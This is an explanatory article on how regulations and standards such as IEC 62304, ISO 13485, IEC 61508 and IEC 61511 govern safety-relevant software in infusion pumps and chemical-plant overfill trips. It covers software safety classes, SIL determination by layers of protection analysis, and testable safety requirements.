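# Safety-relevant software for medical devices and chemical plants: how regulation, quality standards and interface requirements shape its development

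## What regulators require and how a standard becomes binding

Safety-relevant software is software whose failure can injure people or whose task is to prevent injury from another cause. Medical devices and chemical plants both depend on it. Programmers in these industries mostly use ordinary languages and tools, but laws, technical standards and the equipment their software connects to determine much of how they specify, test and document their work.

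A medical device manufacturer designs one product, obtains permission to sell it and ships many identical copies to hospitals. A chemical company usually buys a general-purpose safety controller and has engineers program it for a single site. Device law therefore applies mainly to the manufacturer, while plant law applies mainly to the company that runs the site.

A hospital infusion pump, a typical medical device, pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. Its software reads the keypad, drives the motor, checks the tubing for air and blockages, and sounds the alarm. The most serious hazard, or potential source of harm, is an overdose.

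On the plant side, a typical case is a storage tank that receives a flammable liquid by pipeline. The control system, which keeps the plant running normally, stops the flow when the tank is full. In case it fails, the tank has a second level sensor, a second inlet valve and a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. When the second sensor detects a dangerously high level, the PLC closes the second valve. This automatic shutdown, called an overfill trip, is a safety function, meaning an action that prevents or limits a specific harm. The second sensor, the PLC and the second valve make up a safety instrumented system, which is separate from the control system.

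### Product standards, quality systems and interfaces

Product standards cover the product and how it is engineered. IEC 62304, for example, sets out what a team must do to develop and maintain medical device software, from planning to handling problem reports.

Quality-system rules apply to the company. A quality management system is the set of documented procedures and records a company uses to control its work. It covers matters such as who approves a design, how staff handle complaints and what checks a supplier must pass. ISO 13485 is the quality management standard for medical device manufacturers. For chemical plants, the product standards cover part of this, with clauses on how a company must manage safety work and who is competent to do it.

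Interface requirements cover the software's external interfaces, which are the points where it exchanges information with a person, an instrument, other software or a network. If a hospital's record system sends prescriptions to the pump, the people responsible for the two systems need to agree on the units and on what the pump does when the same message arrives twice. The programmer of the trip has to know what the PLC should do when the level signal disappears. Standards require developers to write these details down, but much of the information comes from outside their own product, for example from the sensor maker's data sheet or the hospital's network.

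Two organisations in Geneva publish the main standards: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

| Standard | Subject | Edition in force, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13485 | Quality management systems of device manufacturers | 2016 |
| ISO 14971 | Risk management for medical devices | 2019 |
| IEC 62304 | Life cycle of medical device software | 2006, with Amendment 1 of 2015 |
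| IEC 61508 | Electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry | 2010 (second edition) |
| IEC 61511 | Safety instrumented systems in the process industries | 2016, Part 1 with Amendment 1 of 2017 |

IEC 61508 is intended partly as a base for industry-specific standards, such as IEC 61511, and partly for use where no such standard exists. In practice, the company that makes a safety PLC follows IEC 61508, and the engineers who program it for a tank follow IEC 61511. Both standards require more rigorous work where the danger is greater, using four safety integrity levels. IEC 62304 does the same with three software safety classes.

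### Verification and validation

All five standards rely on the distinction between verification and validation. Verification means checking that a piece of work meets its specification, while validation means checking that the finished product does what its users need in its real setting. A tester verifies the pump's air alarm by sending a bubble of the specified size down the tubing and timing the alarm. To validate the pump, the manufacturer has nurses program it under ward conditions, with interruptions and drugs with similar names. Validation is necessary because software can meet its specification exactly and still lead a nurse to enter ten times the intended dose if the specification itself is flawed.

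According to the scope summary in IEC (2006), IEC 62304 does not cover validation or final release of the device, even when the device consists entirely of software. A manufacturer that fully complies with IEC 62304 must still validate the pump under ISO 13485.

At the plant, engineers verify each stage of the project and validate the trip after installation by raising the level, or simulating a high level at the sensor, and watching the valve close. IEC 61511 defines this validation more narrowly than device makers do. The installed system has to do what the safety requirements specification states, which covers what each safety function must do, how fast and how reliably. If the specification puts the trip point so high that liquid still arriving while the valve closes spills over the rim, the trip could still pass validation. The hazard analysis and the separate functional safety assessment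 that both plant standards require are meant to catch that error. The draft of the next general part of IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), sets minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate and assess.

### How a standard binds a device manufacturer

ISO and IEC cannot make their standards legally binding; that force has to come from a legislature or an agency. In the foreword to that draft, IEC describes its publications as "recommendations for international use" and adds that it does not itself attest that anybody conforms to them. It sells these publications, and IEC (2026) lists the full set of IEC 61511 documents at 2,088 Swiss francs.

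In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates both the product and the company. Most infusion pumps reach the market through a review called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that the new pump is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The submission includes documents about the software. IEC 62304 is optional at this stage. It is on the FDA's list of recognised standards, and a manufacturer may declare conformity to it instead of describing its own development and maintenance practices. A manufacturer that uses another method must explain it to the reviewer.

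For the company's procedures, the FDA has gone further and turned a standard into law. It issued its first manufacturing rules for devices in 1978 and added controls on design in a revision that took effect in 1997. Since 2 February 2026 the same part of the federal code has been the Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR). FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) explains that the regulation incorporates by reference ISO 13485:2016 and the vocabulary clause of ISO 9000:2015. Incorporation by reference makes the requirements of a named document legally binding without reproducing its text in the code. Where ISO 13485 conflicts with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act or the regulations under it, the Act and those regulations prevail. On 2 February 2026 the FDA also changed how it inspects manufacturers.

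The US regulation incorporates ISO 13485, but not ISO 14971 or IEC 62304. ISO 13485 requires a manufacturer to manage risk, but mentions ISO 14971 only in a note. A US pump manufacturer is therefore legally required to control its design process. It is also under strong practical pressure to follow IEC 62304 for the software part of that process, although the law does not require this.

The European Union's approach relies on a legal presumption. Its Medical Device Regulation has applied since 2021, though MedTech Dive reports that the transition period runs to 2027 or 2028, depending on a device's risk class. An annex sets general safety and performance requirements in broad terms. One requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of the development life cycle, risk management, verification and validation.

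A manufacturer may show conformity in any convincing way, but a harmonised standard makes this easier. European standards bodies adopt the international text and add a Z annex, which matches the standard's clauses to the legal requirements. The European Commission then lists the standard in the Official Journal of the European Union. Once it is listed, authorities must presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements matched to it in the annex.

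ISO 13485 and ISO 14971 are on the list of harmonised standards for the Medical Device Regulation, but IEC 62304 is not. Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device manufacturers, still regards the version with the 2015 amendment as the state of the art, which the Regulation requires of software. IEC 62304 is therefore less binding in Europe than the listed standards, because following it creates no automatic presumption of conformity. A manufacturer who ignores it still has to persuade a reviewer that another method is as good.

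For a pump, the reviewer works at a notified body, a private organisation that EU states authorise to assess medical devices before sale. The notified body examines the technical documentation, audits the quality system and issues a certificate valid for at most five years. The manufacturer may then put the CE mark on the pump. The simplest devices need no notified body.

The time limit on certificates may be removed under a reform that the Commission proposed in December 2025, which is not yet law. According to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum* on the proposal, certificates would in general no longer expire, though periodic reviews and audits would continue. The consultancy NAMSA notes in *Impact on MDR & IVDR Technical Documentation* that manufacturers would still have to meet the general safety and performance requirements. The European Parliament's health committee adopted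 its position on 3 December 2026, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung reported in *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The committee largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the day of the vote, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warned that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members are notified bodies, which have a financial interest in such checks because they earn fees from them, but which also see the files.

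### How a standard binds a plant

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates US chemical plants through its process safety management standard, which is federal law despite its name. It covers sites that hold more than a threshold quantity of certain dangerous chemicals, or at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid in one place. The rule requires employers to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP), but it does not name a standard for safety software.

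An employer chooses which practices to follow, and its choice affects how OSHA judges its compliance. OSHA's *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (2016) instructs inspectors to presume a violation when an employer departs from an applicable "shall" clause in a standard it has adopted, though the employer may still explain why its own approach counts as good practice. Departing from a "should" clause raises no such presumption, and the inspector judges the approach on its merits. The memorandum also warns employers against picking convenient clauses from several standards, because committees write each standard as a package and a mixture may leave a hazard inadequately controlled.

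IEC 61511 gained recognition under this rule through an earlier US standard, S84.01. ISA, the US automation engineers' society, had written to OSHA about S84.01, its standard for safety instrumented systems, including those that run on software. OSHA (2000) replied that it considered S84.01 good practice. An employer that documented it would follow S84.01, and met all of its requirements and OSHA's related ones, would be in compliance for those systems. OSHA declined to make S84.01 the only acceptable standard, and it left employers to decide whether a hazard needs a safety instrumented system. A later letter, which Control Global quoted in *OSHA endorses ISA-84 standards*, gave the same status to ISA's next version, a lightly modified IEC 61511.

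All this depends on the rule covering the plant, and the overfill trip is an awkward case. The rule exempts flammable liquids that a company stores in atmospheric tanks and keeps below their normal boiling point without refrigeration (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). An atmospheric tank holds its contents at about ordinary air pressure, as most large tanks for petrol and similar liquids do. In *Coverage of Stored Flammables Under the Process Safety Management Standard* (1997), OSHA told its regional offices that a judge had applied the exemption even to tanks connected to a process that the rule covers. OSHA had always read the rule as covering such tanks, but it did not appeal because the problem lay in how it had worded the rule.

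In 2009 a petrol tank overflowed at the Caribbean Petroleum terminal in Puerto Rico, and the vapour exploded. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents but cannot make rules, found that the terminal had no automatic system to shut off or divert the flow at a critically high level. It also found that the regulations in force required only a single layer of protection against a catastrophic overfill, and its report, *Caribbean Petroleum Tank Terminal Explosion and Multiple Tank Fires* (2015), lists the lack of redundant or independent safeguards among the regulatory gaps.

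After a later tank fire at an ITC terminal on the Houston Ship Channel, OSHA initially cited ITC under the process safety rule. ITC argued that the same exemption covered its tank, and OSHA dropped those citations in a settlement. AIHA (2023), an association of occupational health professionals, reported that the Board had called on OSHA to abolish the exemption.

Owners of exempt tanks must still comply with the General Duty Clause of the US workplace safety act, which requires employers to protect workers from serious recognised hazards. OSHA wrote in its 2000 letter that a company outside the process safety rule may breach this clause if its safety instrumented systems do not conform to S84.01 and the resulting hazards could seriously harm employees. Because that passage concerns installed systems, it is less help against an owner who, like Caribbean Petroleum, has installed none. The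 industry standard for this kind of tank is API 2350, from the American Petroleum Institute. CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2021) records the Board's decision to close its recommendation to the institute as acceptably answered. API 2350 directs designers of new automatic overfill systems to the US version of IEC 61511, so a tank owner who adopts API 2350 faces much the same requirements.

In the EU, by contrast, the tank's contents bring the site under the law. The Seveso III directive of 2012, named after an Italian town contaminated by a chemical release in 1976, covers sites according to the quantity of dangerous substances they hold. For petrol and other petroleum products, the duties begin at 2,500 tonnes and become heavier at 25,000. A directive binds member states, which must write its content into national law. The operator must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents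 and, at the higher threshold, submit a safety report to the authorities. Seveso III has no list of harmonised standards like the one for medical devices. But operators need to show inspectors that their measures are sufficient, and the obvious way is to follow IEC 61511, the accepted standard for safety instrumented systems. How firmly inspectors insist on it depends on the country.

### Editions in force and revisions under way

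Two of the five standards are undergoing long revisions. Some vendors had announced the second edition of IEC 62304 for August 2026, but it did not appear. Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the first committee draft, from 2025, had drawn just under 1,500 comments and that the working group was preparing a second draft. The institute expected no final draft before 2028 and thought publication could slip to 2029, while IEC's forecast was October 2028. An earlier attempt at a second edition was withdrawn around the turn of 2022. The text in force therefore dates from 2006, with amendments from 2015.

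The new edition of IEC 61508 is much closer to publication. National committees finished voting on the final text of Part 1, the general requirements, on 13 November 2026, but IEC still listed it as in development afterwards. Part 3, on software, had reached the final-draft stage in June. IEC lists new requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change, among the changes to Part 3. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the whole edition. Forecasts from 2025 had given September 2026 for Part 1. The 2010 edition remains current until the new one is published.

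The effect of a new edition of a standard on existing work depends on how the old edition became binding. The QMSR names ISO 13485:2016 by its year, so a later edition would not change US manufacturers' obligations until the FDA amended the regulation. In Europe, the Commission lists dated editions and decides how long manufacturers have to switch. It allowed five years for the new harmonised device standards it adopted in 2026, as RAPS reported in *Commission gives medtech companies 5 years to adapt to symbols standard*. In US plants, the edition the employer chose applies. OSHA does not require a company to upgrade equipment when a committee tightens a standard, unless the new edition expressly applies to existing equipment. An overfill trip from 2005 may keep running under the edition its designers used, as long as the company can document that the trip is designed, maintained, inspected,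 tested and operating safely.

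## Deciding how strictly the software must be developed

Greater danger requires stricter development, so a project starts by working out how strictly it must develop its software. A device manufacturer assigns a software safety class of A, B or C according to how badly the software could injure someone. Plant engineers work out how much rarer the safety function must make accidents. They express this as a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function fails when needed, and a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four bands of PFD.

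### Software safety classes

The manufacturer first assigns a class to the software as a whole. The current class definitions come from the 2015 amendment, which the European standards body CENELEC adopted unchanged as *Medical device software* (2015). They depend on hazardous situations, meaning circumstances that expose people to a hazard. Christian Kaestner, a member of the working group that wrote the amendment, breaks the decision into three steps in *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304*.

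1. List the hazardous situations that a software failure could contribute to. If there are none, the software is class A.
2. For each one, look for protection outside the software and judge how well it works.
3. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is, the software is class A. If it is not, the worst possible injury sets the class: B for a non-serious injury, C for a serious injury or death.

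A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The definition also included the words "directly or indirectly" until an amendment deleted them in 2015. In Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013), one questioner complained that auditors used "indirectly" to put most diagnostic software into class C, since someone can always imagine an unlikely chain of events that ends in death.

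Throughout these steps, the manufacturer must assume a 100% probability that the software will fail. According to Kaestner, this is because the real probability is nearly impossible to estimate. The rule also prevents the circular argument that a team can take less care because it expects its code to be good.

The assumed 100% probability applies to the software failing, not to someone being injured. Kaestner separates the probability that a hazardous situation arises from the probability that it then harms someone, and the second can be low even when the software is certain to fail. Medical Device HQ, a training company, gives the example of faulty software that picks one of five drugs at random. The failure is certain, but the chance that it picks one particular wrong drug is 20%. According to the Johner Institute, manufacturers tend to overlook that the 100% rule is only for determining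 the software's safety class.

The Johner Institute also criticises the class definitions. Classes B and C presuppose an unacceptable risk, yet a manufacturer may not normally sell a device with unacceptable risks. Read literally, the definitions would put all software in devices on the market in class A. They make sense if they describe the risk that would exist without the careful development that the class requires.

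### Credit for protection outside the software

The 2006 edition accepted only hardware as outside protection, and hardware could lower the class by one step at most. According to Team-NB, warnings in the manual, training or a doctor's review of the result did not count. The amendment also accepts independent software systems, health care procedures and other means, and it sets no one-step limit. If the protection is a person who checks a value, the manufacturer usually has to show through usability tests that people catch the error, according to the Johner Institute.

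Protective measures inside the same software do not lower its class. A range check on the dose a nurse enters is worth having, but it runs in the code that the manufacturer must assume will fail. If an independent software system provides the protection, that system is classified by the harm it prevents. According to Team-NB, software that guards against a fatal malfunction is class C even if its own failure would probably never kill anyone.

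A manufacturer may also divide the software into parts with different classes. Each part inherits the class of the whole unless the manufacturer documents why it cannot contribute to equally severe harm. That argument depends on segregation, which prevents parts from disturbing one another through shared data, memory or processor time. The CENELEC text gives the example of parts that run on separate processors with no shared resources. Team-NB regards separate operating-system processes as sufficient in most cases, provided that tests confirm the critical part still gets the resources it needs under load. The whole system keeps the class of its most critical part, and unclassified software counts as class C.

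### What each class adds

| Class | Work required under IEC 62304, as amended in 2015 |
|---|---|
| A | Development plan; written and reviewed requirements; system tests; record of the released version |
| B | All of the above, plus an architecture, including what the team needs from bought-in components; a procedure for avoiding common defects of the chosen technology; verification of each software unit; integration tests |
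| C | All of the above, plus named development standards, methods and tools; identified segregation between parts; a detailed design for each unit and interface, and verification of that design; further acceptance criteria for units, such as fault handling, memory use and behaviour at boundary values |

Most of the requirements on maintenance, version control and problem handling apply to every class. The clause table in LDRA's *Verification of Medical Device Software in Compliance with IEC 62304 1:2006* (2023) shows the same pattern for the 2006 edition, except that class A then needed no system tests. LDRA, which sells testing tools, says that in practice companies verify, integrate and test software of every class, and that the class mainly affects how thoroughly they do so.

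The Johner Institute considers most arguments over whether software belongs in safety class B or C a waste of time, because a professional team would do unit tests and detailed design anyway.

### Classifying the infusion pump

If the pump's software runs the motor too fast while the bag holds a strong opioid, the patient may stop breathing. The manufacturer has to assume that this failure will happen and look for protection outside the software.

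A mechanical limit on motor speed is not enough to prevent an overdose, because a general-purpose pump must be able to deliver plain fluids at several hundred millilitres an hour, and a concentrated opioid can be dangerous at a small fraction of that rate. A nurse who checks the display at the start of the infusion will not see a fault that develops an hour later.

A second processor with its own software could measure the motor's speed and cut the power, which would remove much of the overdose risk. But stopping the pump can also kill a patient who depends on a continuous infusion to maintain blood pressure. The pump's software is therefore class C, and so is the software in the second processor. A part of the software that only exports usage reports may have a lower class if the manufacturer can show that it cannot interfere with the rest.

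### The FDA's documentation levels and the EU's Rule 11

The pump's manufacturer has to deal with two further schemes, which sound similar to the software safety classes but settle other questions.

In the US, the FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), which replaced guidance from 2005, determines how much documentation a manufacturer submits. A submission needs Enhanced documentation if a flaw in the software could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury, and Basic documentation otherwise. Enhanced documentation adds the software design specification and the full protocols and reports of unit and integration tests, which a Basic submission only summarises. The Johner Institute stresses that the level affects what a manufacturer sends to the FDA and does not reduce what it has to produce.

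The FDA wants risk judged before any risk controls are applied, whereas under IEC 62304 controls outside the software can lower its safety class. A device with an excellent hardware safeguard could therefore contain class A software and still need Enhanced documentation. The two schemes agree for infusion pumps, since the FDA says in its pump guidance that these devices should generally follow the Enhanced recommendations.

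In the EU, a device's risk class (I, IIa, IIb or III) determines how closely a notified body examines it. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation sets the class for software. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is class IIa, or IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, or III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body is class IIa, or IIb if a change in a vital sign could mean immediate danger. All other software is class I.

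The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states, interprets the rule in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025). The guidance is not legally binding. According to *Software under the medical devices regulations*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the group applies the monitoring part of the rule only to software that only monitors, because monitoring data usually feed into a decision.

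As the Johner Institute explains, software that drives a device takes the class of that device. The pump is class IIb under a rule other than Rule 11, because it administers medicines in a potentially hazardous way. Its built-in software is therefore also class IIb.

The result changes if the software has its own medical purpose. RAPS describes the guidance's example of a program that controls a class IIa skin scanner and analyses its images for melanoma. Because a wrong cancer diagnosis can be fatal, the program is class III, two classes above the scanner. By the same reasoning, a separate app that recommended opioid doses to the nurse would fall under Rule 11.

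### The plan to replace three classes with two levels

The draft second edition of IEC 62304 would replace the safety classes with two levels of process rigour. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), Level I essentially replaces class A, and Level II replaces B and C. IEC's *Health software* (2021), from an earlier attempt at revision that the committee abandoned, already had a clause on a "software process rigor level".

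The pump would move from class C to Level II with little change. Today's class B software would be affected more, because its developers do not have to write a detailed design. Class A developers may also face more work, because the specification that guides the revision calls for architectural planning at every level, according to slides from the software company Qualio.

Jama Software, a vendor of requirements tools, reported from a webinar that some national committees dislike the specification, although a majority accepted it. The project team is reluctant to depart from it and risk another abandoned project. The Johner Institute describes a discussion in Germany about letting manufacturers set out graded methods in their development plans, which could bring back classes B and C within Level II. For now, manufacturers must still use classes A, B and C because they cannot use a draft to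 claim conformity, as IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) points out.

### Layers of protection analysis

At a plant, engineers consider how severe an accident could be, how often it would happen, and what other safeguards could prevent it. IEC 61508 does not specify the SIL that a particular hazard needs. In the draft of the new Part 1, IEC leaves that choice to people with detailed knowledge of the industry, and another part of the standard gives example methods. Process companies commonly use layers of protection analysis (LOPA).

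The engineers take one cause and one consequence at a time. They estimate how often the cause occurs each year and list the protections that could stop it from leading to the accident. Each protection gets a PFD. Multiplying the frequency of the cause by these PFDs gives the frequency of the accident without the new safety function. The company also decides what frequency it can tolerate, given how many people the accident could hurt. The PFD that the new function must achieve is then:

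required PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ (frequency of the cause × PFDs of the other protections)

For the storage tank, the cause is a failure of the level control that normally stops the flow, which happens 0.1 times a year. An alarm then warns the operator, who can stop the flow by hand but fails to do so one time in ten, a PFD of 0.1. Without a trip, the tank would therefore overflow 0.01 times a year, or once in 100 years. The company tolerates 0.00005 overflows a year, or one in 20,000 years.

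| | Alarm independent of level control | Alarm shares equipment with level control |
|---|---|---|
| Level control failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| PFD of operator response | 0.1 | no credit |
| Overflows per year without the trip | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Tolerable overflows per year | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Required PFD of the trip | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Risk reduction | 200-fold | 2,000-fold |
| SIL | 2 | 3 |

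SIL 2 covers PFDs from 0.001 to below 0.01, and SIL 3 covers those from 0.0001 to below 0.001. The band alone is not a sufficient target, because a trip with a PFD of 0.009 would count as SIL 2 but allow 0.00009 overflows a year, almost twice the tolerable number.

The right-hand column applies when the alarm uses the same level sensor as the control system. If that sensor sticks, the control system keeps filling the tank and the alarm doesn't alert the operator. This happened at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, where a tank's level gauge stuck during filling and the alarms that relied on it never sounded. An independent high-level switch also failed to stop the flow, so petrol overflowed and its vapour exploded.

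Losing the credit for the alarm raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3, which is expensive. Under IEC 61511, a SIL 3 function normally has to keep working with one faulty device, so it needs duplicate sensors and valves. Giving the alarm its own sensor is usually cheaper and brings the requirement back to SIL 2. That sensor must also be separate from the trip's, for the same reason that engineers physically separate control and safety systems.

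### What a SIL means for software

A PFD describes hardware well because plants record how often valves stick and sensors drift, and engineers can add up the figures for the sensor, the PLC and the valve. Software does not wear out. If the trip's program compares the level with the wrong limit, the trip fails every time the level reaches the correct one, and replacing the PLC with an identical one does not help. The standards call this a systematic failure.

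IEC 61508 addresses systematic failures through development methods instead of numerical targets. A component's systematic capability, rated from 1 to 4, expresses how much confidence its development gives that it is fit for a function of the corresponding SIL, if engineers use it as its safety manual directs. Tables in Part 3 of the 2010 edition list techniques and how strongly each is recommended at each SIL. For example, tests that execute every statement are "highly recommended" from SIL 2, and tests that take every branch from SIL 3. A team that omits a highly recommended technique has to justify this in its plan and get the assessor's agreement.

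"SIL 2 software" means software developed with the methods the standard lists for SIL 2. Nobody has shown by measurement that it fails less than one time in a hundred. The IEC's list of changes in the new edition of Part 2 includes a clearer distinction between the required SIL and the achieved systematic capability, which suggests that users of the 2010 text confused the two.

Critics object that nobody has established the link between development methods and failures. John McDermid of the University of York made a similar argument in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001). Committees chose the techniques by expert judgement, and different industries' standards prescribe different techniques for comparable levels. Each step up in safety integrity level (SIL) stands for a tenfold reduction in risk, but there is no good evidence that moving from the SIL 2 techniques to the SIL 3 techniques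 makes software ten times less likely to fail. Critics also worry that teams concentrate on completing the required techniques instead of collecting evidence about the program they are building.

Defenders reply that the standard makes no such claim. The PFD covers random hardware failures, and the methods address known sources of mistakes, such as vague requirements and untested branches. They add that measuring the failure rate by testing instead would take thousands of realistic tests without a failure to support a SIL 3 figure. A common list of methods also gives buyers and assessors something definite to check.

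This is a fair defence of the standard's wording, but it does not remove the problem in the tank calculation. LOPA uses one PFD for the whole trip. Suppose the hardware achieves 0.005 and an undiscovered programming error adds 0.002. The real PFD is then 0.007, and the tank overflows 0.00007 times a year instead of 0.00005, but the company cannot see the difference in its calculations. The methods make such an error less likely by an amount that nobody can state. Engineers can reasonably accept that for a short program that compares one level with one limit, but the critics' objection matters more as programs become longer and more complicated.

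SILs and software safety classes cannot be converted into each other. Team-NB advised that only a risk analysis of the whole system can relate them, because the class reflects possible harm and the SIL reflects how much of the risk reduction depends on one function.

### How classification goes wrong

The most tempting mistake is to give too much credit to other protections. If the tank's engineers count the alarm as a separate protection even though it shares the control system's sensor, they will install a trip with a PFD of 0.005 where they need 0.0005. On paper the company will have met its target, but the tank is likely to overflow once in 2,000 years, ten times as often as the company tolerates. A subtler form of the mistake is to count on an operator who is busy with dozens of other alarms, or who would need 20 minutes to close a valve when the tank will overflow in ten.

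For medical devices, Kaestner lists two similar errors: lowering the software's class because of checks inside that same software, and lowering it because the software does patients more good than harm.

Dividing a system can also hide risk. Instead of one SIL 2 trip, the engineers might propose two SIL 1 trips with a PFD of 0.07 each. The product is 0.0049, just under the required 0.005, but multiplying the PFDs is valid only if the trips fail independently. If both run the same program in the same PLC, one programming error can disable both. A SIL applies to the complete safety function, including the valve, so a PLC certified for SIL 3 does not make the whole trip SIL 3. IEC notes that the new Part 1 can apply to part of a safety function but gives that part no final SIL.

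Device makers may be similarly tempted to move code into a "class A" component even though it shares memory with the dose calculation. Even when the split is genuine, the Johner Institute warns that developers find it hard to follow different rules within one system.

Kaestner describes projects that build impressive features first and do the risk work shortly before release. If the software then turns out to be class C, the team has to write a detailed design for code that already exists, too late for the design to prevent mistakes in it. At a plant, engineers who finish the analysis after ordering a single valve may discover that they need two. Team-NB noted that manufacturers may also have to reclassify correctly classified software during its life, for instance when a change affects the architecture that justified a lower class.

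Classifying software too high also costs money, and LDRA advises manufacturers against it. The Johner Institute, however, recommends developing all medical software to class C standard, partly because discussions about the class can take more time than a lower class would save. Plant engineers have less freedom to do this, because treating every trip as SIL 3 would mean buying, installing and regularly testing extra sensors and valves across the whole site.

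## Turning hazards into requirements that can be tested

The safety class or SIL determines how carefully a team must work, but not what the software has to do. To define that, engineers trace how each hazard could injure someone, decide where to interrupt the sequence, and describe the interruption precisely enough for a tester to tell whether it works. "The pump shall prevent overdoses" is too vague, because two testers could disagree about what counts as an overdose.

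### From hazard to harm in a medical device

ISO 14971 separates the source of danger from the injury. A hazard causes harm only after a sequence of events has put somebody in a hazardous situation. For the pump, one such chain starts with a decimal point:

| Stage | Infusion pump |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Too much morphine, an opioid that slows breathing |
| Sequence of events | The doctor prescribes 2.0 mg an hour. The decimal key does not register, so the nurse enters 20, overlooks the mistake and presses start |
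| Hazardous situation | The pump is delivering ten times the prescribed dose |
| Harm | The patient stops breathing and suffers brain damage or dies |

The manufacturer estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares that risk with limits it set beforehand. The assumption that software fails with 100% probability does not apply to this chain of events, because the software worked correctly and the nurse made a slip. The manufacturer has to judge how often such slips happen from usability tests, complaints and accident reports.

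ISO 14971 also requires a manufacturer to look first for a safer design, then for protective measures, and only then to rely on warnings and training. The pump has to deliver plain fluids quickly, so the manufacturer cannot cap the motor's speed. A clearer keypad helps, but nurses will still mistype now and then, and a tired nurse may forget a warning in the manual. The manufacturer therefore adds a check on the dose rate as a protective measure.

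Many hospital pumps hold a drug library, in which the hospital's pharmacists set limits for each drug and ward. A nurse can override a soft limit after a warning, but cannot override a hard limit. In this example, the pharmacists have set a hard limit of 10 mg an hour for morphine on a surgical ward, and the bag contains 1 mg per millilitre. IEC 62304 requires the manufacturer of class C software to include such risk controls among the software requirements, and to give each requirement its own identifier and a wording that permits a test. The requirement could look like this:

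| Part | PUMP-112: hard limit on dose rate |
|---|---|
| When it applies | A user confirms a new or changed rate for a drug in the library |
| Check | The software calculates the dose rate in mg an hour from the entered rate and the bag's concentration, and compares it with the hard limit for that drug and ward |
| At or below the limit | The software accepts the rate |
| Above the limit | Within 0.5 seconds, the software shows the entered rate and the limit, and offers only correction or cancellation. The motor does not start. An infusion already under way continues at its previous rate |
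| Limit missing or damaged | The software shows an error and does not start the drug from the library |
| Override | None |

A tester can work directly from this table. The pump must accept rates of 9.9 and 10.0 mg an hour but not 10.1 or 20. The tester also tries to change a running infusion from 2 to 20 mg an hour and weighs the delivered fluid to confirm that the flow has stayed the same, then damages the stored limit and repeats the test.

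Developers can also use the table to calculate which errors the check will miss. If the hard limit is L and the prescribed rate is r, the check catches a tenfold error only when 10r is greater than L. With a limit of 10 mg an hour, it catches tenfold errors only for prescriptions above 1 mg an hour. If a nurse enters 8 mg an hour instead of 0.8, the pump accepts it, but a soft limit of 5 mg an hour would at least produce a warning.

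ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to judge the risk that remains and to check whether the new measure has created another. Here the hard limit has created one, because a patient who has taken opioids for years may need 15 mg an hour and the limit would delay the treatment. Nurses who are often delayed like this may switch to a mode that takes only a volume rate, where the drug limits do not apply. Safety requirements often conflict. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, gives the example of train doors, which must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency. For the pump, a common compromise is to give each ward its own limits, with higher limits in the cancer ward than in the surgical ward.

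### From plant drawings to a shutdown specification

Plant engineers usually identify hazards in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team that includes a process engineer, an instrument engineer and an experienced operator goes through the plant drawings section by section. For each section, the team combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, level and temperature to describe possible deviations. It then asks what could cause each deviation, what would follow and what already protects against it.

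"More level" in the storage tank means an overflow. The team records the failed level control as a cause and the operator's alarm as a protection, and passes the case on to the layers of protection analysis, which led to a SIL 2 trip with a PFD of 0.005. "More flow" turns out to matter as well. The tank overflows at 8.5 m, the trip acts at 7.0 m and the level rises by 0.05 m a minute, so the time available is:

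(8.5 m − 7.0 m) ÷ 0.05 m a minute = 30 minutes

If a stronger pump later fills the tank twice as fast, only 15 minutes remain, even though the trip is unchanged. The engineers therefore have to write down the filling rate as an assumption.

They do so in the safety requirements specification, for which IEC 61511 prescribes a long list of contents. The main entries for the tank are:

| Item | TANK-01: overfill trip |
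|---|---|
| Assumptions | Overflow at 8.5 m; filling at no more than 0.05 m a minute |
| Safe state | Inlet valve fully closed |
| Trip point | Level at 7.0 m or above on the trip's own sensor |
| Response time | Valve fully closed within 3 minutes of the level reaching 7.0 m |
| Reliability | SIL 2, with a PFD of 0.005 or lower |
| Sensor fault | If the signal is outside its valid range for 5 seconds, the PLC closes the valve and sounds an alarm |
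| Loss of power or air | A spring closes the valve |
| Reset | The valve stays closed when the level falls. An operator resets the trip by hand, which is possible only below 6.8 m, and then opens the valve with a separate command |
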